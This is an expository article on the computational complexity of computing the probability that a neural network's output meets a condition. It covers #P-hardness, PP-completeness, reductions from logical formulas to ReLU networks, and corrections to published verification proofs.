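# How hard it is to compute the probability that a neural network produces a given output

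## What does it mean to compute the probability of a network's output?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, does fixed arithmetic on them and returns a number or a list of numbers. If its inputs are random, its outputs are random too, and the output probability is how often they meet a chosen condition. For example, it could be how often an image classifier labels random noise as a cat, or how often a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) continues prompts of a certain kind with a certain word. How hard this probability is to compute is a question for computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

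Most of the practical interest is in rare outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that a model trained to behave well on average can still produce very bad outputs on a few inputs. Those inputs can become much more common after release, especially if someone is looking for them. Heavy use can also make rare failures likely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. At the low end of that range, a failure has about a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once in a billion independent inputs, and is nearly certain to occur in ten billion.

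Some attempts to explain what a network does also involve output probabilities. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) counts part of an input as relevant to a classifier's decision if fixing that part and randomising the rest leaves the classifier's score nearly constant. Checking this for a yes-or-no classifier requires knowing the probability that its answer stays the same.

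### The definition

Wu and Hilton's definition has four ingredients: a set of possible inputs, a probability distribution D over them, a model M, and a condition C that equals 1 if the output qualifies and 0 if it does not. The output probability is

Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), where x is a random input from D.

Since C only takes the values 0 and 1, this probability is also the expected value of C(M(x)). To compute it by hand, one would check every input and add up the probabilities of those whose output qualifies. When the network's own output is always 0 or 1, its average output equals the probability that it outputs 1, which is why research on average outputs is relevant to output probabilities.

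The networks in most of the theory are ReLU networks. Neurons stand in layers, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result through ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers by zero. Macdonald and colleagues write the whole network as one nested formula. With weight matrices W1 to WL and bias vectors b1 to bL, a network with two hidden layers computes

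W3 · ReLU(W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2) + b3,

and a deeper one just nests further. The number of hidden layers is the depth, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width. The weights and biases do not change while the input varies.

Three input distributions cover nearly all the work on the subject. The simplest is uniform bits: the input is a string of n zeros and ones, and all 2^n strings are equally likely. The output probability is then a fraction, the number of qualifying strings divided by 2^n. Another is the Gaussian distribution, where each input coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses it to define the average output of a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is another name for a plain layered network. There are infinitely many Gaussian inputs, so the sum turns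 into an integral. Its value is usually a number with endless decimals, and "exact" can only mean correct to as many digits as one requests. (The same work draws the weights at random as well. That randomness serves a different purpose: it fixes which networks a method has to handle well on average.)

A language model's input is text, split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Wu and Hilton built eight text distributions by picking the token at each position independently from a distribution for that position. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produces jumbled English words. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible texts of only ten tokens.

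In all these cases the network is deterministic and the randomness comes from outside. Wu and Hilton keep their language models deterministic by always taking the token with the highest score, a setting called temperature 0. In everyday use, a program usually draws the next token at random from the probabilities the network assigns to all possible tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The output then varies even when the prompt is fixed, and the output probability refers to these draws. The network's last layer already gives the probability of a single token, so it doesn't need to be estimated. The probability that a longer text meets a condition, such as containing a certain word, is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that meet it, and their number multiplies with every token.

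We can treat a language model as a deterministic function by making its random draws part of a random input, so the definition above applies unchanged. *The Power of Randomness*, a textbook chapter on algorithms that toss coins, treats such an algorithm the same way, as a deterministic function of the ordinary input and the list of coin tosses.

### A network with eight inputs

Take the logical formula (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3), where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, use it to illustrate how a logical formula becomes a ReLU network. One way to build the network needs three neurons and a final subtraction:

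- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the AND.
- h2 = 1 − x3, which is 1 exactly when x3 is 0. This is the NOT. On bits the value is never negative, so a ReLU leaves it alone.
- output = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), which is 0 only if h1 and h2 are both 0. This is the OR.

The first hidden layer contains h1 and h2, and the second contains the neuron inside the last formula, so the depth is 2 and the widths are 2 and 1. The network has eight possible inputs.

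| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | 1 − h1 − h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the eight rows end in 1, so with uniform random bits the probability of output 1 is 5/8. We can also use the table to see how relevant particular input bits are to an output. For example, the input 1, 1, 1 gives output 1. If we hold x1 and x2 at 1 and randomise x3, the output is always 1. If we hold only one bit at 1 and randomise the other two, the output is 1 in three cases out of four when that bit is x1, and in one case out of four when it is x3.

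Listing every input in a table works for any network whose inputs are bits, but each extra input bit doubles the number of rows. Thirty bits give about a billion rows. A hundred bits give about 10^30, which would take a computer that checks a billion rows a second about 40 trillion years. Even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits.

There is a much quicker way for this formula. Half of all inputs have x3 = 0 and make the formula true. Of the other half, the quarter with x1 = x2 = 1 also make it true, so the probability is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. This shortcut works because the two parts of the formula share no variable. The same formula can be written as (x1 OR NOT x3) AND (x2 OR NOT x3). Each bracket is true with probability 3/4, but multiplying these probabilities gives 9/16, which is wrong because both brackets contain x3 and so are not independent. The mistake is easy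 to correct with three variables, but for formulas with hundreds of overlapping brackets, no known method of correcting it always works and is always fast.

### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory mainly distinguishes problems that can be solved in polynomial time from those that cannot. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of its input length n, such as n^2 or n^3. Here the input is a description of the network, including all its weights and biases. For n = 100, n^3 is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30, as in the table above. The distinction is rough, because an algorithm that takes n^50 steps also counts as polynomial but would be useless. However, it does not depend on the computer or on how the problem is written down.

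The relevant classes of problems differ in what we want to know about a set of candidates. A network whose inputs are bits gives an example of nearly every class.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a given network outputs 1 on a given input, since an algorithm can run the network and check the output.

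NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a network outputs 1 on at least one input. Such an input may be hard to find, but running the network on it once confirms the answer.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the counting version: on how many inputs does the network output 1? Formally, a #P problem is to count the candidates that a polynomial-time check accepts. In the example the count is 5. A probability is not a whole number, so strictly speaking the output probability on uniform bits is not itself a #P problem, but it is a #P count divided by 2^n. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, introduce the class with just such a case. In a directed graph where every node fails with probability 1/2, the chance that a path survives between two nodes is the number of surviving graphs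 with a path, over 2^n.

The PP version of the problem is to decide whether more than half of the inputs give output 1, without needing the exact count. In the example, five of the eight inputs do, so the answer is yes.

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, with at least a 2/3 chance of being right on every input. The 2/3 is arbitrary, because repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as needed. One example is deciding whether two long algebraic expressions are equal. Multiplying them out can take exponentially long, but if they differ, they almost always give different values at random numbers from a large enough range. This guarantee holds for every pair of expressions, and the only randomness is in the algorithm's own choices.

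PP and BPP have similar definitions but differ greatly in difficulty. If a network on 100 bits outputs 1 on exactly one more than half of its inputs, detecting that majority by random sampling would take an astronomical number of samples. Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the hardness of such threshold questions to these borderline cases. If the true probability is guaranteed not to be close to the threshold, random sampling settles the question and the difficulty drops from PP to BPP. Without that guarantee, answering majority questions is as hard as counting exactly. To find out whether a formula on n variables has at least k solutions, one can add a variable y and build a new formula that matches the original when y = 0 and a dummy formula with exactly 2^n − k + 1 solutions when y = 1. More than half of the assignments to the n + 1 variables satisfy the new formula exactly when the original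 has at least k solutions. Halving the range of possible counts with each question gives the exact count after about n + 1 majority questions, or four for the formula above. So PP has polynomial-time algorithms if and only if #P does.

Most hardness proofs use logical formulas, usually in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of variables or negated variables. The rewritten example, (x1 OR NOT x3) AND (x2 OR NOT x3), is a CNF formula with two clauses. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, which is a choice of values for the variables that makes the formula true. #SAT is the problem of counting its satisfying assignments. SAT is in NP and #SAT is in #P.

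A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another, such that an answer to the second gives an answer to the first. Turning the example formula into a network was a reduction, because anyone who can count the network's qualifying inputs can count the formula's satisfying assignments. A reduction that preserves the number of solutions exactly, as this one does, is called parsimonious. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) also uses a parsimonious reduction, from formulas with three-variable clauses, to establish hardness for narrow ReLU networks. A reduction from formulas to networks proves that the network problem is at least as hard as the formula problem, but it doesn't prove that the formula problem is at least as hard as the network problem.

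A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For #P, a reduction may use a solver for the target problem many times, as long as the total work stays polynomial. Arora and Barak prove that #SAT is #P-complete because the standard translation of NP problems into SAT preserves the number of solutions. A polynomial-time algorithm for #SAT, or for any other #P-hard problem, would therefore give one for every problem in #P.

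Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since the count is zero only when there are none. It can be much harder. Arora and Barak give the example of cycles in a directed graph, which are closed routes that visit no point twice. Checking whether a graph has a cycle takes time proportional to the graph's size, but a polynomial-time method for counting its cycles would prove that P equals NP.

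In 1989, Toda's theorem showed how much harder counting is in general. It concerns the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP. NP questions have the form "is there an x such that...". Questions at the next level have the form "is there an x such that for every y...", and each further level adds one more switch between "there is" and "for every". In the example, a second-level question is whether some value of x3 makes the output 1 whatever x1 and x2 are. The value 0 does, but no value of x1 makes the output 1 whatever x2 and x3 are. By Toda's theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm that may look up exact counts for formulas can answer every question in the hierarchy. A fast and exact method for computing a network's output probabilities would therefore also give a fast method for answering all these questions, even though none of them involves counting.

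Part of that consequence was known before Toda's theorem, as Arora and Barak point out. Polynomial-time counting would make P equal to NP, and the hierarchy would then collapse to P. Toda's theorem adds that if #SAT had an algorithm slower than polynomial but still well below exponential time, every problem in the hierarchy would have one too. Nobody knows how to derive the same result from an equally fast algorithm for SAT.

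Claims that an output probability is hard to compute rest on unproven beliefs, either that P differs from NP or that some #P problems, which are counting problems, have no polynomial-time algorithm. Calling the probability "hard" means that an efficient method for computing it would disprove one of these beliefs. The belief about counting is safer, because it follows from P differing from NP and might hold even if P equals NP, since no known argument leads from P = NP to fast exact counting. Still, a proof that counting is hard seems a long way off. It would also separate P from the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and even that separation is an open problem, although the class is believed to be far larger than P.

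Hardness in this sense also concerns the worst case. It rules out a method that is fast and correct on every network, but the networks people build may or may not be among the hard ones.

### Exact, additive and relative

"Computing the probability" can mean three different tasks, and the theoretical results differ for each. Let p be the true probability and q the algorithm's answer. The strictest task is to compute the probability exactly, so that q = p. The second is to approximate it within an additive error of ε, so that q differs from p by at most ε. The third is to approximate it within a relative error of ε, so that q differs from p by at most ε times p. If an algorithm returns 0.6 for the eight-input network, where the true probability is 0.625, the additive error is 0.025 and the relative error is 0.025/0.625, or 4 per cent.

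Additive and relative error differ little when p is of middling size, but they can differ greatly when p is small. Suppose a network produces some output with probability one in a billion, and a method estimates that probability as zero. The additive error is only 0.000000001, but the relative error is 1, or 100 per cent. If the network handles a billion inputs a day, the estimate implies that it will never produce this output, when it actually does so about once a day.

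Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and reports the fraction that qualifies, also typically fails this way. With far fewer than 1/p samples, the fraction is almost always exactly zero. Wu and Hilton remark that such a result doesn't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

An estimate with a small enough additive error can give the exact answer. On n uniform bits, the true probability is a multiple of 1/2^n, so rounding an estimate that is off by less than half that distance gives the exact value. For the network with eight possible inputs, an estimate of 0.61 is good enough, because the nearest multiple of 1/8 is 5/8. For a hundred bits, the estimate would have to be right to about thirty decimal places, which makes the task as hard as exact counting. With a moderate ε such as 0.01, randomised algorithms can do the additive task. *The Power of Randomness*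 makes this connection precise by showing that, for logical circuits, telling an average above p + ε from one of at most p is a complete problem for the version of BPP in which one of the two cases is guaranteed to hold.

An answer with relative error below 1 is zero exactly when p is zero. Solving the relative task therefore also determines whether any input produces the output, which for general formulas is SAT. Yet the relative task appears to be easier than exact counting. *Randomness and Counting*, another textbook chapter, restates the result that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to exact counting. Approximate counting in the relative sense, by contrast, reduces to NP with the help of random choices. If P equalled NP, relative approximations of every #P count could be computed in polynomial time, but exact counts might still be intractable.

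Relative error also has a flaw as a measure for rare outputs. An estimate of zero has relative error 1 however rare the output is, while an estimate a thousand times too high has relative error 999. A method that assigns a dangerous output zero probability therefore scores better than one that greatly overestimates its probability. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton score their estimators with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate and grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero.

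## Why is the exact probability #P-hard?

A simple procedure turns any CNF formula into a ReLU network that outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. If we could compute the network's output probability exactly, we could count the formula's satisfying assignments, and counting them is #P-complete. This completes the proof for binary inputs. Real-valued inputs need an extra step, which is worked out less carefully than the rest in the published theorems.

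### From a formula to a network

Any CNF formula with n variables and m clauses can be turned into a network with one input bit per variable. Each clause is made up of literals. A literal is either a variable x, with value x, or its negation, with value 1 − x.

If s is the sum of the literals in a clause, the value of the clause is

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − s).

When every literal is false, s is 0, the ReLU returns 1 and c is 0. When at least one literal is true, 1 − s is zero or negative, the ReLU returns 0 and c is 1. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true literals would count three times as much as a clause with one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses this formula in a proof about checking networks for errors.

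To combine the m clauses with AND, the network computes

output = ReLU(c1 + c2 + ... + cm − (m − 1)).

The sum is m if all clauses are true and at most m − 1 if any clause is false. So the network outputs 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all other bit strings.

We can simplify the network to two hidden layers, one with m neurons and one with a single neuron. For each clause, let h = ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 if the assignment violates the clause and 0 otherwise. Since c = 1 − h, the output equals ReLU(1 − h1 − h2 − ... − hm).

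For example, the clauses of (x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x3) give h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(1 − (1 − x1) − x3) = ReLU(x1 − x3).

| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

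Four of the eight rows end in 1, so on uniform random bits the output probability is 1/2. Multiplying by 2^3 gives 4, the number of satisfying assignments. In general,

number of satisfying assignments = 2^n × output probability.

The procedure builds the network in one pass over the formula, without going through the rows of the table. It creates one neuron per clause and one output neuron, so a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses becomes a network with 1,001 neurons, even though that network has 2^300 possible inputs. A polynomial-time algorithm for the exact output probability would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for #SAT, and through #SAT for every problem in #P. Because the output is always 0 or 1, its average equals the probability that it is 1, so computing the exact average is also #P-hard.

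### Why bit inputs are no harder than #P

The reduction shows that counting a network's qualifying inputs is at least as hard as #SAT. For bit inputs and rational weights, it is also no harder than #SAT, because the problem is in #P. Running the network on an input checks in polynomial time whether that input qualifies.

The argument works as long as the numbers inside the network stay short enough to write down. They do, because a ReLU network multiplies computed values only by fixed weights, never by each other. Let q be a common denominator of all the weights and biases, let b be at least 1 and at least as large as any of them in absolute value, and let w be the largest number of values that enter a layer. After j layers, every value is a whole number divided by q^j, and its size is at most (b(w + 1))^j. The number of digits therefore grows in proportion to the depth. *Computational Math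 with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) uses the same calculation to bound how much computation it takes to run a network exactly. If neurons squared their inputs, the number of digits could double at every layer, and this argument would fail for deep networks.

Counting the bit strings on which a ReLU network gives a certain output is therefore #P-complete. Because every problem in #P reduces to #SAT, a fast #SAT solver could also be used to count these strings, which the reduction alone does not show.

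### Asking only for a majority

Even deciding whether the output probability exceeds one half is PP-complete. The problem is in PP by definition, since running the network is a polynomial-time check. It is also PP-hard, because every problem in PP reduces to it. A problem in PP asks whether more than half of the n-bit candidates pass some polynomial-time check. For candidates of a fixed length, a polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can carry out the check. We then replace each gate with neurons, using the formulas from the previous section's example. The resulting network has the same n input bits and outputs 1 on exactly the candidates that pass, so more than half of its inputs give output 1 if and only if more than half of the candidates pass.

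This network may be as deep as the circuit. To get the same result with two hidden layers, we have to go through a CNF formula, and a parsimonious reduction is not quite enough. The standard translation of a circuit into a CNF formula adds a helper variable for each gate. The candidate determines the value of every gate, so the number K of solutions stays the same. But the number of assignments grows from 2^n to 2^(n+a), where a is the number of helper variables, so even if most candidates were solutions, only a tiny fraction of the assignments are.

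To fix this, we add a new variable y to every clause of the translated formula, and then add one long clause, (NOT y OR z1 OR ... OR z(a+1)), where the z's are any a + 1 of the other variables. If y = 0, the long clause is true and the translated formula remains, with its K solutions. If y = 1, all the other clauses are true, and the long clause fails only when all a + 1 of the z's are 0, which happens for 2^(n−1) of the 2^(n+a) assignments to the other variables. The total number of solutions is therefore K + 2^(n+a) − 2^(n−1), which is more than half of all 2^(n+a+1) assignments exactly when K is greater than 2^(n−1).

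Akmal and Williams proved in 2021 that the majority question has a polynomial-time algorithm for formulas with at most three literals per clause, even though counting their solutions exactly is #P-complete. So a reduction from these formulas is enough to show that exact counting is hard, but not that the majority question is.

Majority questions also appear inside harder problems. Wäldchen and colleagues ask whether fixing some set of at most k input bits keeps a Boolean function's output unchanged with probability at least δ. They prove that this problem is NP^PP-complete for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. In an NP^PP problem we search for a solution, as in NP, but checking a proposed solution means answering a PP question. Wäldchen and colleagues exclude δ = 1 because the check is then easier, since one input that changes the output is enough to reject a set.

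### Inputs that are real numbers

Most networks take real numbers as inputs, and with such inputs the clause network's output probability no longer gives the number of satisfying assignments. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 in the example are independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The output is exactly 1 when x1 + x2 is at least 1 and x1 is at most x3, which has probability 1/6. Multiplying by 8 gives 4/3, but there are 4 satisfying assignments.

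The remedy is to round each input to a bit before it reaches the clauses. A ReLU network can't round perfectly, because it computes a continuous function and rounding jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* describes the same obstruction for reading off the first binary digit of a real number. But a network can compute a steep ramp,

r(t) = ReLU((t − 1/2)/d) − ReLU((t − 1/2)/d − 1),

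which is 0 up to t = 1/2, climbs in a straight line, and is 1 from t = 1/2 + d onwards. The following derivation shows that a sufficiently steep ramp preserves the count.

1. Let b be the bit that is 1 if t > 1/2 and 0 otherwise. For a uniform t this is a fair coin toss, and the ramp returns b unless t lies between 1/2 and 1/2 + d. That happens with probability d.
2. With n inputs, the chance that at least one of them lands on its ramp is at most nd. Otherwise the clause network receives exactly the bits b1 to bn and gives the right answer for them.
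3. The output probability p therefore differs from (number of satisfying assignments)/2^n by at most nd, whatever the network does when an input lands on a ramp.
4. Choose d = 2^(−n)/(4n), so that nd = 2^(−n)/4. Then 2^n × p is within 1/4 of the number of satisfying assignments. Rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the count.

In the example, n = 3 and d = 1/96. The integral gives an output probability of about 0.487. Multiplying this by 8 gives about 3.90, which rounds to 4. The average output would work just as well as the probability, since the output always lies between 0 and 1.

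The proof also works if the algorithm returns p with an additive error smaller than 2^(−n)/4, because the total error after multiplying by 2^n is still below 1/2 and rounding still gives the right integer. Computing p to roughly n + 3 correct binary digits is therefore already #P-hard, so the hardness does not come from having to output infinitely many digits. For real-valued inputs, the problem is #P-hard but not #P-complete, because the probability is a volume and the answer to a #P problem must be a count.

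For Gaussian inputs, the only change is that the ramp should start at 0, because a standard Gaussian input is positive with probability 1/2. The Gaussian density never exceeds 0.4, so an input lands on a ramp of width d with probability at most 0.4d, and the same d is more than small enough. The argument also works for other distributions with independent coordinates, as long as we know each coordinate's median and the density near it is not too high.

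A single uniform real number can replace all n inputs, because its binary digits are independent fair coin tosses. The network rounds the number to get the first digit, then doubles the number, subtracts the digit and repeats these steps to get the next one. As before, each of the n roundings goes wrong with probability at most d.

#### Replacing large weights by depth

The slope of the ramp is 1/d, or 4n × 2^n. Writing this number down takes only a little more than n binary digits, so the description of the network stays short and the reduction runs in polynomial time. But with 30 inputs the slope is about 129 billion, so the hardness might depend on weights that no real network has.

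It does not, because extra layers can do the same work with weights no larger than 2. Start with u = ReLU(t − 1/2), and then repeatedly replace u by

ReLU(2u) − ReLU(2u − 1),

which doubles u and cuts it off at 1. After k repetitions the result is 0 for t up to 1/2 and rises to 1 with slope 2^k. About n + 2 + log2(n) repetitions make this at least as steep as the ramp we need. For 30 inputs that is 37 additional layers with two neurons per input. The same layers work for Gaussian inputs if we start from u = ReLU(t).

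#### A published relative of this argument

Feischl and colleagues published a closely related construction for the average output of a network on uniform real inputs. Each of their ramps rises from 0 at 1/2 to 1 at 1 − η, where η is a constant slightly below 1/2, so the ramps do not get steeper as n grows. All the weights come from a fixed finite set, and three hidden layers are enough.

If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the network outputs 0 everywhere. For any input, the nearest corner of the cube violates some clause, so each literal in that clause has a value of at most 1/2 at the input. The ramps map these values to 0, so the clause and the output are also 0. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the network outputs 1 on a small cube of side η at the corresponding corner, so the average output is at least η^n.

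An algorithm that can distinguish 0 from η^n therefore solves SAT. From this, Feischl and colleagues derive limits on how quickly any algorithm can approximate the average, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis roughly means that for SAT with long clauses, no method is much faster than trying every assignment. Their ramps use a constant η, so the average shows whether solutions exist but not exactly how many there are. If we instead let η approach 1/2 so that 1 − 2η = 2^(−n)/(4n), the argument above recovers the exact count from the same network, but the weights then grow with n.

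### Where the theorem comes from

Leslie Valiant supplied the counting half of the proof in 1979. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) cites his paper *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* for the #P-completeness of counting solutions to formulas with three-literal clauses. Valiant also proved that counting is #P-complete for some formulas that are trivial to satisfy, such as those in which every clause is a pair of variables without negations. Setting every variable to 1 satisfies such a formula, so the corresponding network outputs 1 on that input, but the probability that it outputs 1 is still #P-hard to compute.

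The translation into networks comes from research on verification, which asks whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. The appendix of *Reluplex* presents a proof that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, using the clause formula given earlier. On bit inputs the reduction works. To extend it to real inputs between 0 and 1, Katz and colleagues add a test that is supposed to force every input close to 0 or 1. It requires that

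ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

be at most ε, for a small positive ε. But at x = 1/2 both terms are 0, so 1/2 passes the test, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 does. The consequences are serious, because if every variable is 1/2, the literals of a three-literal clause add up to 3/2 and the clause counts as true. The all-halves input would then "satisfy" every such formula, including the unsatisfiable ones.

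*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) upholds the claim of NP-completeness but corrects both halves of the proof. Sälzer and Lange point out problems with how the proof turns real inputs into bits and give a corrected construction. They credit a later version of the *Reluplex* paper with a separate repair. The other half of the proof assumed that a qualifying real input can be written with reasonably few digits. To justify this, they guess which linear piece each neuron uses, which leaves a linear program with rational coefficients. If such a program has a solution, it has one of polynomial length.

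Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 restricts x to 0 and 1, because for x between 0 and 1 the left side is the distance from x to the nearer of the two. If we subtract these distances inside the last ReLU of the clause network, the network outputs 1 at the satisfying assignments and nowhere else in the cube. The number of real inputs with output 1 then equals the number of satisfying assignments. But the probability that a random real input gives output 1 is zero for every formula, because finitely many points have no volume. A proof about probability therefore needs a different fix from a proof about existence. It needs every satisfying assignment to fill a region of known volume, but it can tolerate spurious inputs if they are rare enough, whereas a single one ruins a proof about existence.

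### What the 2023 theorem counts

Marzari and colleagues turned the verification question into a counting problem, #DNN-Verification. Given a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, the task is to count the inputs that meet the first condition and produce outputs that meet the second. Dividing this count by the number of permitted inputs gives what they call the violation rate, which they interpret as the probability that the network violates a safety requirement. They proved that #DNN-Verification is #P-complete and built a program that approximates the count.

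The proof reuses the *Reluplex* reduction, which matches satisfying assignments one to one with qualifying inputs. It is correct under its assumption that the inputs are 0 or 1. Marzari and colleagues also claim that any input that makes all clauses true must consist of zeros and ones. This is false for real inputs, since two literals with value 1/2 are enough to make a clause true. They suggest relaxing the assumption with an "ε discretization" but do not work it out.

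The problem as defined is to count the qualifying inputs, not to find their probability. In a real-valued domain there are usually infinitely many, so the count doesn't measure how much of the domain they fill. Marzari and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the inputs lie on a finite grid, ultimately the grid of numbers a computer can represent. In their worked example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and steps of 0.01 has 10,201 possible inputs, of which 8,951 (87.7 per cent) violate the requirement. Steps of 0.001 would give about a million possible inputs and roughly a hundred times as many violations, but the rate should hardly change. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) therefore write in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for continuous inputs, the count should be viewed as a portion of the input space, though they still cite the #P-completeness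 theorem for it.

The theorem can be made rigorous on a finite grid without very large weights. Suppose each input takes one of 2^p evenly spaced values, from 0 to 1 − 2^(−p). Half of these values are below 1/2. A ramp that rises from 0 at 1/2 − 2^(−p) to 1 at 1/2 fits between two neighbouring grid values, so it rounds every input correctly. Each assignment of the formula then corresponds to the same number of grid points, so the violation rate is exactly the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. The ramp's slope is 2^p, which doesn't depend on the number of inputs if the number format is fixed. Counting the violating grid points is also in #P, because each grid point has a short description and a computer can check it by running the network.

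So counting the qualifying points on such a grid is #P-complete. Corsi and colleagues instead consider the portion of a continuous space, and computing that is #P-hard by the ramp argument. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* proves #P-completeness with only three neurons per layer, so neither version depends on the network being wide, at least for some discrete sets of inputs.

### What the result rules out

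If some #P problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, then every polynomial-time algorithm for the exact output probability gives a wrong answer, or no answer, on some ReLU networks. Different algorithms can fail on different networks.

Complexity theory describes how the work of computing the output probability grows over an infinite family of networks, so it can't classify a single network as hard. For any one network on bit inputs, the probability is a fixed fraction, and a program that prints that fraction is correct and fast, even though finding the fraction may take a long time. #P-hardness also doesn't specify how fast the work must grow. It would be compatible with an algorithm that takes 1.01^n steps for n input bits, which would be usable for several hundred inputs.

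The difficulty of computing the exact probability can vary widely from one network to another. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Marzari and colleagues ran a standard verifier on five of them to check one safety requirement. For two of the five, it proved within 90 seconds that no input violates the requirement, so the violation rate is exactly zero. For other networks of the same size, their exact counting program had no answer after 24 hours. The #P-hardness theorem applies to neither case, because it concerns ReLU networks as a class, not particular networks.

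## How simple must a network be before the exact probability is easy?

The network in the hardness proof has a neuron for every clause of the formula, but the problem is also hard for much smaller networks. It is hard for a single neuron if the weights are very long numbers, and for a network with one input and three neurons per layer if the network is deep.

### One neuron on random bits

A threshold neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum s of its inputs is at least a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are bits and the weights and T are whole numbers, the difference of two ReLU neurons, ReLU(s − T + 1) − ReLU(s − T), gives the same output. So any problem that is hard for one threshold neuron is also hard for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width 2.

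Some input makes the neuron output 1 exactly when its positive weights sum to at least T, which is trivial to check. But counting such inputs is #P-complete, as Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, so for this task one neuron is in the same class as a deep ReLU network. A decision tree is easier, since a branch that tests k bits covers exactly 1/2^k of the inputs.

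The neuron's counting problem is better known as knapsack counting. Given items of various weights and a bag that can carry a weight b, the problem is to count the selections of items that fit. A neuron with threshold b + 1 outputs 0 on exactly those selections.

We can show this is hard by encoding a formula in the digits of the weights. For (x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1 OR x3) from the previous section, we give each variable and each clause its own decimal digit. Each variable gets two weights, one for "true" and one for "false". Each of these weights has a 1 in the variable's digit and in the digit of every clause that the choice satisfies. Each clause also gets a filler weight.

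| Weight | x1 | x2 | x3 | Clause 1 | Clause 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| filler 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| filler 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No column adds up to more than 3, so nothing carries into the next digit. A selection that sums to 11,122 must therefore contain exactly one of the two weights for each variable, and so represents an assignment. Each clause's column must total 2, and its filler adds at most 1, so the assignment must satisfy the clause. Each satisfying assignment allows only one choice of fillers. Four selections therefore sum to 11,122, one for each satisfying assignment, and a neuron with these eight weights outputs 1 on four more inputs at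 threshold 11,122 than at threshold 11,123. The same method works for clauses with three literals, using a target digit of 4 and two fillers worth 1 and 2 for each clause.

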